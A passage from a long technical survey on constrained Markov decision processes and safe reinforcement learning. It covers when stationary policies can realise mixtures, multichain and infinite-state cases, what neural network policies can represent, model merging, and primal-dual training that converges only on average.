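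With long-run averages, the realising policy has two advantages that it lacked under discounting. First, it no longer depends on where runs start, because the starting distribution has dropped out of the equations. Second, it gives more control over individual runs. In a finite unichain environment, almost every run of a stationary policy has a long-run average cost equal to the expected one, so almost every run of the realising policy spends 5/11 of its time in state 2. Under the mixture, half of the runs spend no time there and the other half spend 10/11. If the designer limits this share to 1/2 in every run, the realising policy meets the limit, but half of the mixture's runs exceed it.

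Altman and Shwartz prove that only the limiting share of each action in each state matters, however the agent produces it, so the agent doesn't need to randomise. In the modified waiting task, it could count its steps in state 1 and move on at every twelfth. This policy isn't stationary, because it needs a counter, but its frequencies are the same. The result also helps an agent that learns as it acts, since its early mistakes have no effect on a long-run average.

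With infinitely many states or actions, the unichain condition is not enough, because the long-run frequencies of states and actions can sum to less than 1. Altman and Shwartz give the example of an agent that moves from state 1 to 2 to 3 and so on, incurring a cost of 1 at every step. Its frequency in each state is zero, although its average cost is 1. Another of their examples has one state and an action for every positive whole number n, with a cost of 1 + 1/n. Every stationary policy has an average cost above 1, but a policy that takes action 1, then 2, then 3 and so on has an average cost of exactly 1. If the bound is 1, that policy is safe and no stationary policy is. To exclude such cases, Altman and Shwartz require the agent to spend almost all of its time within some finite set of states and actions.

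### The waiting task in the long run

In the original waiting task, the agent never leaves state 2. "Always stay" therefore has two recurrent classes, state 1 and state 2, so the environment is multichain (not unichain).

Suppose the agent starts in state 1. If a stationary policy moves with positive probability, the agent eventually moves, and its long-run share of time in state 2 is 1. If the policy never moves, the share is 0. The fair mixture of "always stay" and "move at once" has a share of 1/2, which no stationary policy can match. The achievable frequencies still form a convex set, so the second premise holds, but the third fails because stationary policies cannot produce every member of that set.

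The best safe stationary policy can therefore earn much less reward than a safe mixture. Suppose each step in state 2 earns 1, and the agent may spend at most half of its time there on average. "Move at once" is now unsafe on its own. The best safe stationary policy is "always stay", which earns 0, while the fair mixture is safe and earns 1/2.

The flow equations force x(1, move) to be zero, because nothing flows back into state 1 to replace what moves out. They otherwise allow any split of time between the two states. Dividing the half-and-half frequencies by the state totals gives the policy "always stay", which has these frequencies only if half of the runs start in state 2.

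Under discounting, by contrast, the task always has a realising policy. For a general discount factor, the fair mixture has d(1, stay) = 1/2 and d(1, move) = (1 − γ)/2, so the probability of moving is

p = (1 − γ)/(2 − γ)

which tends to 0 as γ approaches 1.

| Discount factor | Probability of moving, p | Discounted share in state 2 | Long-run share in state 2 under the same policy |
|---|---|---|---|
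| 0.9 | 1/11 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1/101 | 0.495 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 1/1001 | 0.4995 | 1 |
| limit as γ approaches 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

As γ approaches 1, the agent waits longer before it moves, and the discounted share settles near 1/2. But the long-run share is 1 for any positive probability of moving, however small, and drops to 0 in the limit, where the agent never moves.

Training with γ = 0.99 can therefore badly mislead a designer who cares about the long run. The policy that moves with probability 1/101 meets a bound of 1/2 on the discounted share, but over its first 1,000 steps the agent spends about 90% of its time in state 2 on average, and that share keeps rising.

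*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives a similar example about reaching a target. The agent can wait or leave, and leaving is as likely to take it to an unsafe region as to the target. It must avoid the unsafe region with probability at least 0.9, so it should leave in a fifth of runs. A stationary policy leaves either in every run or in none. A mixture solves the problem by waiting for ever with probability 0.8 and leaving at once with probability 0.2.

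Wagner and colleagues report that stationary policies are sufficient if the reward and the constraint both favour a high probability of reaching some final region. The designer can then ignore policies that wait for ever, because waiting for ever helps with neither. If the constraint is instead to stay out of a region, waiting for ever can be the safest option, and a stationary policy cannot wait for ever in some runs but not in others.

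The paper is mainly about tasks that never finish, such as servicing several sites repeatedly while returning regularly to a charger. For these tasks, even a mixture of deterministic stationary policies can fail. At a hub between two sites, each deterministic policy visits only one site forever, but an agent that randomises at the hub keeps visiting both. For one objective and one constraint of this kind, Wagner and colleagues prove that a mixture of two randomised stationary policies is always enough. A mixture of two deterministic ones is also enough if the agent has one extra bit of memory to record which of the two regions it visited last.

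### Remedies with a little memory

A designer could keep the coin toss at the start, but there are other solutions. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, a 1984 paper by Hordijk and Kallenberg, gives an algorithm for the general multichain case. The optimal policy there is randomised and nonstationary, according to the paper, which also gives conditions under which a stationary policy is enough.

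The linear program for multichain problems has two tables of unknowns. The first holds the long-run frequencies x(s, a), which satisfy the flow equations above. The second, y(s, a), describes how the agent gets from its starting state to the place where it settles. A further equation for each state connects them:

x(s′) + Σ y(s′, a) = μ(s′) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) y(s, a)

The first sum runs over the actions in s′ and the second over all pairs of state and action. In the waiting task, the fair mixture has x(1, stay) = 1/2, x(2) = 1/2 and y(1, move) = 1/2. State 1 appears in both tables, with a different action in each, because half of the runs stay there and the other half move on to state 2. A stationary policy cannot reproduce this split because it has only one rule for state 1.

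*Achieving target state-action frequencies in multichain average-reward Markov decision processes* (Krass and Vrieze, 2002) separates these two roles in time. It shows that two stationary policies can produce any achievable table of frequencies if the agent follows the first until a random switching time and the second from then on. In the waiting task, the first policy could be "move at once" and the second "always stay", with the switch at step 0 or step 1 with equal probability. If the switch comes at step 0, the agent never moves. The method requires very little computation beyond finding the target frequencies.

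Krass and Vrieze also show that a stationary policy is always sufficient after the designer adds certain states and actions to the model. For the waiting task, we can add a state "settled in 1", which the agent cannot leave, and an action "settle" that leads there from state 1. A policy that settles with probability 1/2 and moves with probability 1/2 is stationary in the larger model and has the right frequencies. The extra state amounts to one bit of memory, and the agent makes its random choice when it first acts.

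*Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (Sun and Pappas, 2026) applies the coin toss at the start to a scheduler that decides which of K sensors may transmit at each step. A remote controller acts on the latest reports it has received, and the aim is to minimise the average cost of acting on outdated ones. Each sensor has a limit on how often it may transmit in the long run, and all sensors together have a further limit. The problem is multichain because a deterministic scheduler may stop updating some source for ever, which freezes the controller's estimate of that source at its last value.

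They prove that one random choice at the first step, among at most K + 1 deterministic stationary policies, is optimal. With K + 1 limits, the usual count would be up to K + 2 policies, but one fewer is enough here because only one sensor can transmit at a time, which makes the overall frequency the sum of the individual ones. After the random choice, the scheduler steers the system into a recurrent class of the chosen policy and follows that policy from then on. The steps taken to reach that class do not affect the long-run average.

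In a test with three sources and two sensors, the overall limit of one transmission every two steps fell between the transmission frequencies of two neighbouring deterministic policies, so the optimal policy had to randomise. If a single coin toss at the start chooses between the two, the limit holds on average over the toss, but in runs where the coin picks the busier policy, the sensors exceed the limit for ever.

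Stationary policies do much better in this system than in the waiting task because the scheduler can get from any state to any other. Suppose the waiting task also allowed this, so that an agent in state 2 could stay or go back. A policy that changes state with probability 0.001 at every step would then spend half its time in each state, like the fair mixture, and would differ from it only by moving once per thousand steps on average.

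The same method works in any finite environment where the agent can get from every state to every other. The designer adds to the mixture's frequencies a tiny share of those of a policy that tries every action in every state, and divides each state-action frequency by the frequency of its state. The resulting policy can reach every state from every other, so its flow equations have only one solution. Its expected rewards and costs are as close to the mixture's as the designer wants, though a small safety margin may be necessary if a bound is tight. The drawback is slow convergence, since an agent that changes state once in a thousand steps needs many thousands of steps before its average settles.

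### Safe on average, but not from here

In ordinary unconstrained problems, an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it reaches. This is Bellman's principle, and most algorithms for decision processes depend on it. In *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), Haviv found that the principle can fail in multichain problems with bounds on expected frequencies, even if there is only one optimal policy.

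A robot in a building with two floors illustrates the problem. A lift takes the robot to an empty floor or an occupied one, with probability 1/2 each, and the robot stays there forever. On the empty floor it has nothing to do. On the occupied floor it can work, which earns 1 and disturbs somebody at each step, or it can stand idle. The designer requires the expected long-run share of steps that disturb somebody to be at most 1/2.

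The best policy is to work at every step on the occupied floor. Half of the runs end up there, so the expected share is exactly 1/2. But once the robot reaches that floor, it will disturb people at every step. If the designer applied the same bound again at that point, the policy would be unsafe. It is safe at the start only because the expectation includes the runs that end up on the empty floor.

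Chong, Miller and Adaska (2012), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, argue that the principle survives in a modified form. In Haviv's example, only one policy satisfies the constraint, and that policy stops being optimal if the agent starts in a state it would otherwise reach later. They distinguish arriving in this state from starting there, and show that the policy remains optimal if the constraint changes along the way. In the building, the bound would rise to 1 on the occupied floor and fall to 0 on the empty one, and the average would still be 1/2. Gan and Mandal's agent similarly updates an expected cost at every step. Changing the bound restores the principle, but it doesn't settle whether a designer should accept a bound of 1 on the occupied floor.

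Haviv's alternative is to limit the long-run average in every run. This removes the problem because the early part of a run doesn't affect its long-run average, so a run that satisfies the limit as a whole also satisfies it from any later step onwards. In the building example, a robot on the occupied floor may then work in at most half of its steps. It can follow a stationary policy that tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to work, and its expected reward falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

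The same change removes the mixture's advantage in the waiting task, because all of its extra reward came from runs that individually exceeded the limit. If every run must meet the limit of 1/2, the agent must never move, since any run that enters state 2 has a long-run share of 1. "Always stay" is then optimal, so the designer loses nothing by using a stationary policy.

This conflict does not arise in unichain environments either. There, a stationary policy has the same long-run average cost from every starting state, so a policy that is safe from the initial state is also safe from the agent's current state.

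### Totals that can be infinite

The simplest case among tasks that end is an absorbing model, in which the expected time to the end is finite under every policy. The realisation theorem holds here as it does with discounting. Piunovskiy and Zhang note that the expected time also has a single finite upper bound across all policies.

Many tasks are not absorbing, because a bad policy can go on forever. The waiting task is an example if we treat state 2 as the end. The fair mixture then has an expected number of moves N(1, move) = 1/2 and an infinite expected number of stays, since half of its runs never end. Dividing 1/2 by infinity gives a move probability of 0, so the resulting policy never moves. Any stationary policy that moves with positive probability moves exactly once in almost every run, so its expected number of moves is 1, and no stationary policy matches the mixture's 1/2.

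Piunovskiy and Zhang show that the theory still holds if the designer can ignore policies with infinite occupation. They assume that all costs are non-negative, that some safe policy has a finite total for every cost, and that every policy with infinite occupation has an infinite total for at least one cost. Under these assumptions and mild continuity conditions, a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic stationary policies is optimal for a problem with K bounds. Charging for every step before the end is one way to ensure that policies with infinite occupation have an infinite total cost.

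However, individual stationary policies can be harder to split into deterministic ones. In the waiting task with state 2 as the end, an agent that moves with probability 1/11 spends 11 steps in state 1 on average. One deterministic policy spends one step there and the other spends infinitely many, so no mixture of the two has an average of 11. In a similar example from Piunovskiy and Zhang, every deterministic stationary policy that ends in finite expected time has an expected cost of 2.5, and a randomised one has an expected cost of 3. All of these policies are safe under a bound of 3, but no mixture of deterministic stationary policies has the same occupation measure as the randomised one.

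With infinitely many states, a policy's expected number of visits can be finite for each state but infinite in total. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* states that a matching stationary policy exists whenever the state space splits into countably many parts with a finite expected number of visits to each. This condition always holds with discounting, but without it the condition does not guarantee a matching policy, as the example of a robot in an endless corridor shows.

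The robot starts at position 1, and the exit is at position 0. It follows a policy with memory that takes it past position k with probability 1/2ᵏ. In those runs, it goes back and forth between k and k + 1 until it has made the outward step 4ᵏ times. It always leaves through the exit in the end. The expected number of steps from k to k + 1 is therefore 4ᵏ/2ᵏ = 2ᵏ, and the expected number of steps back is the same. At each position, the expected number of outward steps is twice the expected number of inward steps, so dividing the expected step counts gives a stationary policy that moves outwards with probability 2/3. Under this policy, the robot reaches the exit from position 1 in only half of its runs and drifts away forever in the rest. The two policies have different occupation measures, even though the expected number of visits to each position is finite under the original policy. Piunovskiy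 and Zhang also refer to published examples of such failures by Feinberg and Sonin.

### Continuous state spaces

A robot's position or temperature can take any value in a range, so the states are uncountable. Recent results for this setting usually assume that the model is uniformly absorbing, meaning that the expected time remaining after step n shrinks toward zero as n grows, at the same rate for all policies. Discounting always satisfies this condition if we treat it as a risk of interruption at each step.

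An absorbing model need not be uniformly absorbing. Suppose an agent picks a positive whole number n, then has to do n steps of work with probability 1/n and none otherwise. The expected work is one step for every n. But for any time t, the agent can pick n so large that nearly all of this expected work comes after t.

*On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) studies a class of stationary policies that control theory calls chattering policies. A chattering policy has a fixed finite list of deterministic stationary policies. In each state, the agent picks one of them at random, with probabilities that may depend on the state, and takes the action it prescribes. The realising policy of a mixture of two deterministic stationary policies has this form. In the junction task, it picks A with probability 1/2 at junction 1 and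 with probability 1 at junction 2. Per-step mixing is also a chattering policy, but it uses the same probabilities in every state.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that in a uniformly absorbing model, any achievable list of n expected totals can be matched by a chattering policy that uses at most n + 1 deterministic policies. The result covers history-dependent policies and their mixtures, and it needs no continuity conditions. Their later work gives the same bound for start-of-run mixtures, but rewriting a given chattering policy as a start-of-run mixture can take more deterministic policies than the chattering policy uses. In the junction task, for example, the per-step mixture uses only A and B, but rewriting it took three deterministic policies.

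The Feinberg–Piunovskiy theorem states that in a uniformly absorbing, atomless model, where no single state has positive probability, deterministic stationary policies achieve every outcome profile that any policy can achieve, so the agent need not randomise. The discounted result for atomless models in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* concerned only optimal policies and required continuity. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau give two new proofs of the theorem and extend it to more general state spaces.

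A single deterministic stationary policy can therefore match the expected reward and expected safety costs of a mixture of two safe policies. Suppose the agent in the junction task reaches each junction at a random point across the width of the road. It can then take action a at junction 1 if it is on the left half of the road and action b if it is on the right, and always take action a at junction 2. Half of its runs end in X, half in Y and none in H, as with the fair coin.

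This policy matches the listed totals but not the whole occupation measure, because it always plays action a on the left side of junction 1, while the fair mixture plays a on only half of its visits there. The theorem also fails if the agent has to randomise in a state that has positive probability. For example, if every run starts from the same charging dock and the agent has to choose its route there, its position is not random and so cannot replace the coin.

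## What a neural network policy can represent

A realising policy needs specific action probabilities in each state. A table can store them, but most modern agents use a neural network, which computes the probabilities for all states from one shared set of parameters. Changing a parameter to correct the behaviour in one state usually changes the behaviour in others. A network's policy class is the set of policies it can produce over all settings of its parameters. This class can contain two safe policies but not the policy that realises their mixture.

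### Two safe policies with nothing safe in between

Suppose the network in the junction task ignores which junction the agent is at, and so plays a with the same probability p at both. The network is policy A when p = 1 and policy B when p = 0. No single p gives the realising policy of their fair mixture, because that policy needs different probabilities at the two junctions. Any p strictly between 0 and 1 amounts to per-step mixing and sends a fraction p(1 − p) of runs into the hazard. If the bound is zero, A and B are therefore the only safe policies this network can represent.

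The fleet of robots, where at most 60% may end in X and at most 60% in Y, fares worse. With this network, a share p² ends in X and a share 1 − p in Y, so p must be between 0.4 and about 0.775. At least 17% of the robots then end in the hazard, although an unrestricted stationary policy can keep them all out of it.

Networks in practical use have similar limits. Paternain and colleagues point out that policy networks usually output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Suppose one policy steers a robot 20 degrees to the left of an obstacle and another steers it 20 degrees to the right. An equal mixture of the two steers left in half of the runs and right in the other half. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance is centred on the obstacle, so if the obstacle covers 10 degrees on either side, the robot hits it in 38% of runs.

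*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* notes that the stationary policy realising an average of occupation measures may not be in the parametrised class. The paper's guarantee for its training method therefore includes an error term that depends on what the network can express. This term limits how close the reward gets to the optimum and how closely the policy keeps to its bound, and longer training does not remove it.

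Even a network with separate parameters for every state usually cannot represent every stationary policy exactly. Most networks compute a number for each action, called a logit, and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials. These probabilities are never exactly 0 or 1, so a softmax policy always reaches the hazard in some runs and cannot meet a bound of zero, though it can come arbitrarily close. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, prove that softmax tables approximate every stationary policy to any accuracy, and that the logits they need grow only logarithmically as the required accuracy increases. With two actions, a gap of 6.9 between the logits gives the action with the larger logit a probability of about 0.999.

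### How small errors add up

Suppose a network matches the realising policy only approximately. In each state, take the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities and add them up, and let ε be the largest such sum. Paternain and colleagues prove that the two occupation measures, compared in the same way over all pairs of state and action, differ by at most

ε/(1 − γ)

To see why, consider the gap between the two policies' state-action probabilities at step t. At each step, the difference in how the policies choose actions adds at most ε to the gap, and the environment cannot widen the gap left from earlier steps. The gap at step t is therefore at most (t + 1)ε. Averaging this bound over t with the discounted weights gives ε/(1 − γ).

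For ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.99. Two occupation measures differ by at most 2, so the guarantee is already weak at γ = 0.99 and vacuous for γ ≥ 0.995.

This matters for safety bounds with little slack. If a cost lies between 0 and 1 at every step, its expected discounted total can change by at most ε/(2(1 − γ)²). The table compares this guarantee with the waiting task, where each step in state 2 costs 1 and the network's probability of moving is 0.005 too high. (The probability of staying is then 0.005 too low, so ε is 0.01.)

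| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible expected cost | 10 | 100 |
| Guaranteed limit on the change in expected cost | 0.5 | 50 |
| Expected cost of the fair mixture | 4.5 | 49.5 |
| Expected cost with the network's error | 4.63 | 59.6 |

The guarantee is pessimistic here, but a small error can still make the network unsafe. With a bound of 50 at γ = 0.99, the mixture is safe, while an error of half a percentage point in one probability puts the network almost 10 over the bound. A designer could leave room for such errors by aiming for a stricter bound, if any policy satisfies it. To guarantee a change of at most 1 at γ = 0.99, the network would have to match the probabilities to within ε = 0.0002.

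The same proof gives a more useful result that replaces the largest error over all states with the average error, weighted by the realising policy's occupation of each state. A designer who trains the network on recorded runs of the mixture, weighted by γᵗ as before, can estimate this average error on other recorded runs.

### The duality gap comes back

Among all stationary policies, a designer can replace the bounds with well-chosen penalties in the reward without changing the optimal value, because the duality gap is zero. In a restricted class of policies, the gap can be positive. One example uses the network that ignores which junction it is at, with a reward of 1 for ending in X and no discounting. The constraint limits the expected number of uses of action a at junction 1 to 1/2.

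The best unrestricted policy plays a with probability 1/2 at junction 1 and always at junction 2, which earns 1/2. The network has to keep p at or below 1/2, and since it reaches X with probability p², it earns at most 1/4. With a price of λ per unit of cost, the designer maximises

p² − λ(p − 1/2)

This curve bends upwards, so its maximum is always at p = 0 or p = 1. The lowest maximum over all multipliers λ is 1/2, at λ = 1, where A and B are equally good. The duality gap is therefore 1/4. A coin toss between A and B at the start of each run would achieve 1/2, but no single setting of this network does.

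For richer classes, Paternain and colleagues limit the damage. If the class can match every policy to within ε, the lowest maximum that the network achieves over all prices falls short of the best safe reward of any policy by at most

(B₀ + B‖λ‖) ε/(1 − γ)

where B₀ and B are the largest possible reward and cost in a single step, and ‖λ‖ is the sum of the best prices for slightly stricter bounds. The formula is correct for discounted averages per step. For discounted totals, the loss can be larger by another factor of 1/(1 − γ), which the paper's proof leaves out. For instance, suppose an agent earns 1 for every step in state 1 of the waiting task, and its network cannot push the probability of moving below 0.005. With γ = 0.99 it loses 33 of a possible 100, although the formula with ε = 0.01 would allow a loss of only 1.

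The Lagrange multipliers in the formula grow as the bounds get tighter. If no policy can satisfy the stricter bounds, the multipliers are infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. This is always the case in the junction task with a bound of zero.

The paper also tests the effect in a small grid world. An agent must cross a river to reach a goal, and must avoid the shorter of two bridges with 99% probability. When the researchers forced neighbouring squares to share the same action probabilities, the duality gap grew with the size of the shared blocks. With the largest blocks, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

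### Averaging logits and parameters

Even if the class contains the realising policy, averaging two networks is not a way to find it. In the junction task, let z be the logit of action a minus the logit of action b. A network with z = 10 at both junctions is almost exactly policy A, and one with z = −10 is almost exactly policy B. Under each, fewer than one run in 20,000 ends in the hazard. Averaging their logits gives z = 0 at both junctions. The resulting policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, and a quarter of its runs end in the hazard.

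Averaging the logits can give a worse result than per-step mixing. Policy B never visits junction 2, so its logits there don't affect its own behaviour and training does little to control them, but they do affect how safe the average is. If B happens to have z = −30 at junction 2, the average there is −10. The agent reaches junction 2 in half of its runs and then almost always steps into the hazard. If B has z = 0 there instead, the average is 5, and the agent steps into the hazard in fewer than 1% of the runs that reach junction 2.

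Averaging parameters is also a problem because different parameters can produce the same policy. For example, a small network might have two hidden units, one that responds to positive inputs and one that responds to negative inputs. Swapping the units and their connections doesn't change the output. But if we average the original network with the swapped one, the opposite weights cancel and the output is zero for every input. Averaging two networks that both encode policy A can therefore produce a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability at every junction and encounters the hazard in a quarter of runs.

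Wolf and colleagues call averaging in parameter space "generally ill-defined for policy networks". Milosevic and Scherf describe the same difficulty geometrically, as a highly non-convex map from network parameters to occupation measures.

A designer who can run both networks can do better by combining their action probabilities with the mixture formula, which needs only one other input, a weight for each state. A third network can learn this weight by training as a classifier that predicts which policy was acting, given a state from a recorded run of the mixture. If its estimate of the weight is off by at most 0.005 in every state, ε is at most 0.01.

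### Experiments with merged models

Merging works better in practice than the swapped network suggests, mainly because people usually merge models that started from the same parameters, so their hidden units still correspond. Several recent experiments test merging on conflicting objectives.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter language model with different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. For each new weight, they merged the two trained versions on either side of it and compared the result with a model trained directly for that weight. Of the shortcuts they compared, merging came closest overall to direct training, but it did not match the directly trained model at a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Their models differ from the base model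 by small adapters, each a product of two matrices, and merging averages each matrix separately across the two adapters. The merged product contains cross terms that neither adapter has, so even the change to the model's weights is not the average of the two original changes.

Other results are less favourable. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) merged a model trained only for helpfulness with one trained only for harmlessness, and concluded that merging such specialists "can hardly achieve" good trade-offs between conflicting objectives. *LEMUR* (2026), a study of agents that learn from several teachers, interpolated between two control policies that started from the same parameters but learned from different teachers, and found no adequate compromise among the interpolated policies.

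One explanation, from *Merge and Guide* (2025), is that parameter changes interfere only mildly when each model has learned a different task, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness often demand opposite changes to the same answer. This explanation is incomplete, because the merged model of Choudhary and Chaudhary lost most of its ability to grade harm even though grading and refusing are different tasks. By contrast, *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), which studies how to generate dangerous traffic situations for testing self-driving cars, argues that interpolating between two expert models comes close to the best parameters for a mixed reward. It concedes that the interpolated model may be at a local optimum or a saddle point, where small changes bring no improvement although better parameters exist elsewhere.

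A directly trained model is a demanding standard, because it may do better than any mixture of the original two. For safety, the more relevant comparison is with the straight line between the originals' outcome profiles. A designer can always reach that line by keeping both models and choosing one at random before each conversation. If a merged model has a higher expected cost than this random choice, it may break a bound that both originals satisfy. Tsoi and Dönmez's comparison with direct training does not show whether the merged model's expected cost is higher. This is easy to check by scoring the two originals and the merged model on the same prompts, then comparing the merged model's scores with the weighted averages of the originals' scores.

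### A path of safe policies

There is a path between two safe policies that avoids these problems. As the mixture weight w goes from 0 to 1, the policy that realises the mixture moves from π₂ to π₁. Each expected total changes linearly with w between its values under the two original policies, so every policy on the path is safe.

Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, use this path to prove that the policies whose reward reaches a given level form a connected set, so any one of them can be changed continuously into any other without the reward falling below that level. Their formula is the mixture formula with long-run frequencies in place of discounted shares. They do not consider safety bounds, but the path does not depend on the reward function, so it works for every reward and every cost at once. The set of safe policies is therefore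 connected for any number of bounds.

The proof assumes that the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy. Zeng and colleagues say that the result extends easily to discounting, but unvisited states then need some care. In the junction task, the realising policy plays a at junction 2 for any w above zero, whereas B plays b there, so the path jumps at w = 0. Changing B's behaviour at junction 2 gradually from b to a before increasing w removes the jump. An agent following B never reaches junction 2, so this change does not affect reward or safety.

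Zeng and colleagues prove that the set of good parameters is also connected for neural networks, but under stronger conditions. Every state must have a distinct input, the first layer must have at least twice as many units as there are states, and the later layers must become steadily narrower. The activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input, must be strictly increasing or decreasing and take all real values, as the common "leaky ReLU" does. The path between two good networks first changes the parameters without changing the policy, until the networks agree in all layers but one. It then adjusts the remaining layer so that the network's output follows the realising policies. This path is generally curved, so its existence does not guarantee that averaging the two networks' parameters gives a safe policy.

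Zeng and colleagues suggest using the path to choose among equally good policies, for example to find one that uses less energy. They acknowledge that the required width is impractical for large problems. An agent with 20 on-off sensors can be in about a million states, so its first layer would need more than two million units. The guarantee does not cover narrower networks, and the network that ignores which junction it is at has no safe path from A to B.

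## What constrained training returns: a sequence of policies or a single one

Even if a safe stationary policy exists and a network can represent it, training may never produce it. Constrained training generates a long series of policies, called iterates. Many proofs cover only the average over the series, which is a mixture, but engineers usually deploy the last iterate.

### Training with adjustable prices

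The most common approach, primal-dual training, searches for a good policy and for the right prices (Lagrange multipliers) at the same time. Each safety cost i starts with a price λᵢ, often zero. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. Improve the policy on the reward minus the priced costs, with any ordinary reinforcement learning method.
2. Estimate the policy's expected total Cᵢ of each cost, compare it with the limit uᵢ, and update the price:

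λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η (Cᵢ − uᵢ))

The step size η sets how fast the Lagrange multipliers change. A multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the corresponding bound and falls while the policy stays below it. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this rule with a separate multiplier for each constraint.

The guarantees are about averages because of how the Lagrange multiplier is updated. Each update raises it by at least η times the excess, Cᵢ − uᵢ, so after K updates from zero, the multiplier is at least η times the sum of the excesses. If it never goes above Λ, the average excess is at most Λ/(ηK). With Λ = 5, η = 0.1 and K = 10,000, that bound is 0.005. But half of the policies could exceed the limit by 1 while the other half stay below it by 1.

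The average of the iterates' outcome profiles is the profile of a start-of-run mixture that picks each iterate with equal probability. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, call such mixtures impractical. The mixture requires storing every iterate, and the bounds hold only in expectation over the random choice, so the selected policy may violate them badly.

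The last policy can be bad because prices and policy chase each other. A high price makes the policy cautious, its cost falls below the limit, the price drops, and the cost rises again. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a simple kind of problem. In its smallest version, one number x tries to increase the product xy and another number y tries to decrease it:

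x ← x + αy, y ← y − αx

The solution is x = y = 0, but each simultaneous update multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, and (x, y) spirals outwards.

### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the switching never stops. An agent moves between three regions, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and as much of the rest as possible in R0.

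A simple stationary policy solves the problem by choosing between the two available actions with equal probability in every region. The agent then spends a third of its time in each region, which is the most time the requirements allow for R0.

Now replace the requirements with prices. The agent earns 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2. (These prices are bonuses because the requirements are minimum amounts.)

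| Prices | Best policy | Does it meet both requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to R0 at every opportunity, which takes up half of the time | No |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R1 for ever | No |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R2 for ever | No |
| Both exactly 1 | Every policy is equally good | Some do |

The duality gap is zero, so Lagrange multipliers of exactly 1 give the correct optimal reward, but they do not determine which policy achieves it, because all policies tie at those multipliers. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread. For any fixed multipliers, some deterministic policy is optimal, so if only randomised policies solve the constrained problem, the correct multipliers must leave several policies tied.

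In the first demonstration, the agent follows an optimal policy for the current Lagrange multipliers during each 10-step rollout, and the multipliers are then updated with a step size of 0.5. The policy is still switching at rollout 989, when the multiplier for R1 passes 1 and the probability of staying in R1 jumps from 0 to 1. Over all rollouts, the agent spends an average of a third of its time in R1, although no individual policy solves the problem.

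The second demonstration improves the policy in small gradient steps, as most practical algorithms do, and runs for 400,000 rollouts. The multiplier for R1 passes 1 at about rollout 382,000, but the policy does not switch until about rollout 390,000 because the agent has to relearn its behavior. The multiplier keeps rising during this delay, so the temporary violations are larger than in the first demonstration. Stopping training at an arbitrary point would again leave the designer with a policy that fails the task, even though the average over rollouts is correct.

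### Two meanings of the average policy

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues suggest recovering the optimal policy by averaging the iterates π₀, π₁ and so on:

π̄ = (1/K) (π₀ + π₁ + … + π_K₋₁)

The paper defines a policy by its action probabilities π(a | s), so the formula as written averages those probabilities. This per-step mixing does not in general have the long-run behaviour the paper claims for it.

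The error appears in the monitoring problem. Suppose that, while both Lagrange multipliers are below 1, the agent chooses evenly between R1 and R2 whenever it is in R0. It then spends half its time in R0 and a quarter in each of the others. To average a third everywhere, training must use this policy in two thirds of the rollouts, "stay in R1" in a sixth and "stay in R2" in a sixth. Averaging the action probabilities with these weights gives a 1/6 probability of staying in R1, because only the "stay in R1" policy ever stays there.

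The realisation formula weights each policy by the time it spends in R1. "Stay in R1" contributes 1/6 × 1 = 1/6, and the policy that keeps returning to R0 contributes 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. These are equal, so the realising policy stays with probability 1/2. The same holds in R2, so the realising policy is the fair-coin policy that solves the problem.

| How to average the iterates | Probability of staying in R1 or R2 | Time in R0 | Time in R1 | Time in R2 |
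|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the action probabilities | 1/6 | 5/11 | 3/11 | 3/11 |
| Average the long-run frequencies | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first method falls short of both requirements, since 3/11 is only about 27%.

Lu and colleagues use the same formula for their mixture, but explain that using it means drawing one of the stored policies at random. This makes the expected shares in the monitoring problem correct. But each run follows a single policy for ever, and each of these policies breaks at least one requirement. The realising policy meets both requirements in almost every run.

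### Prices as part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead recommend making the switching part of the agent's behaviour. They train one policy that takes both the state and the current Lagrange multipliers as inputs. During training, the algorithm samples many combinations of states and multipliers, and the policy learns the best behaviour for each. After deployment, the agent keeps updating the multipliers based on what happens during its run.

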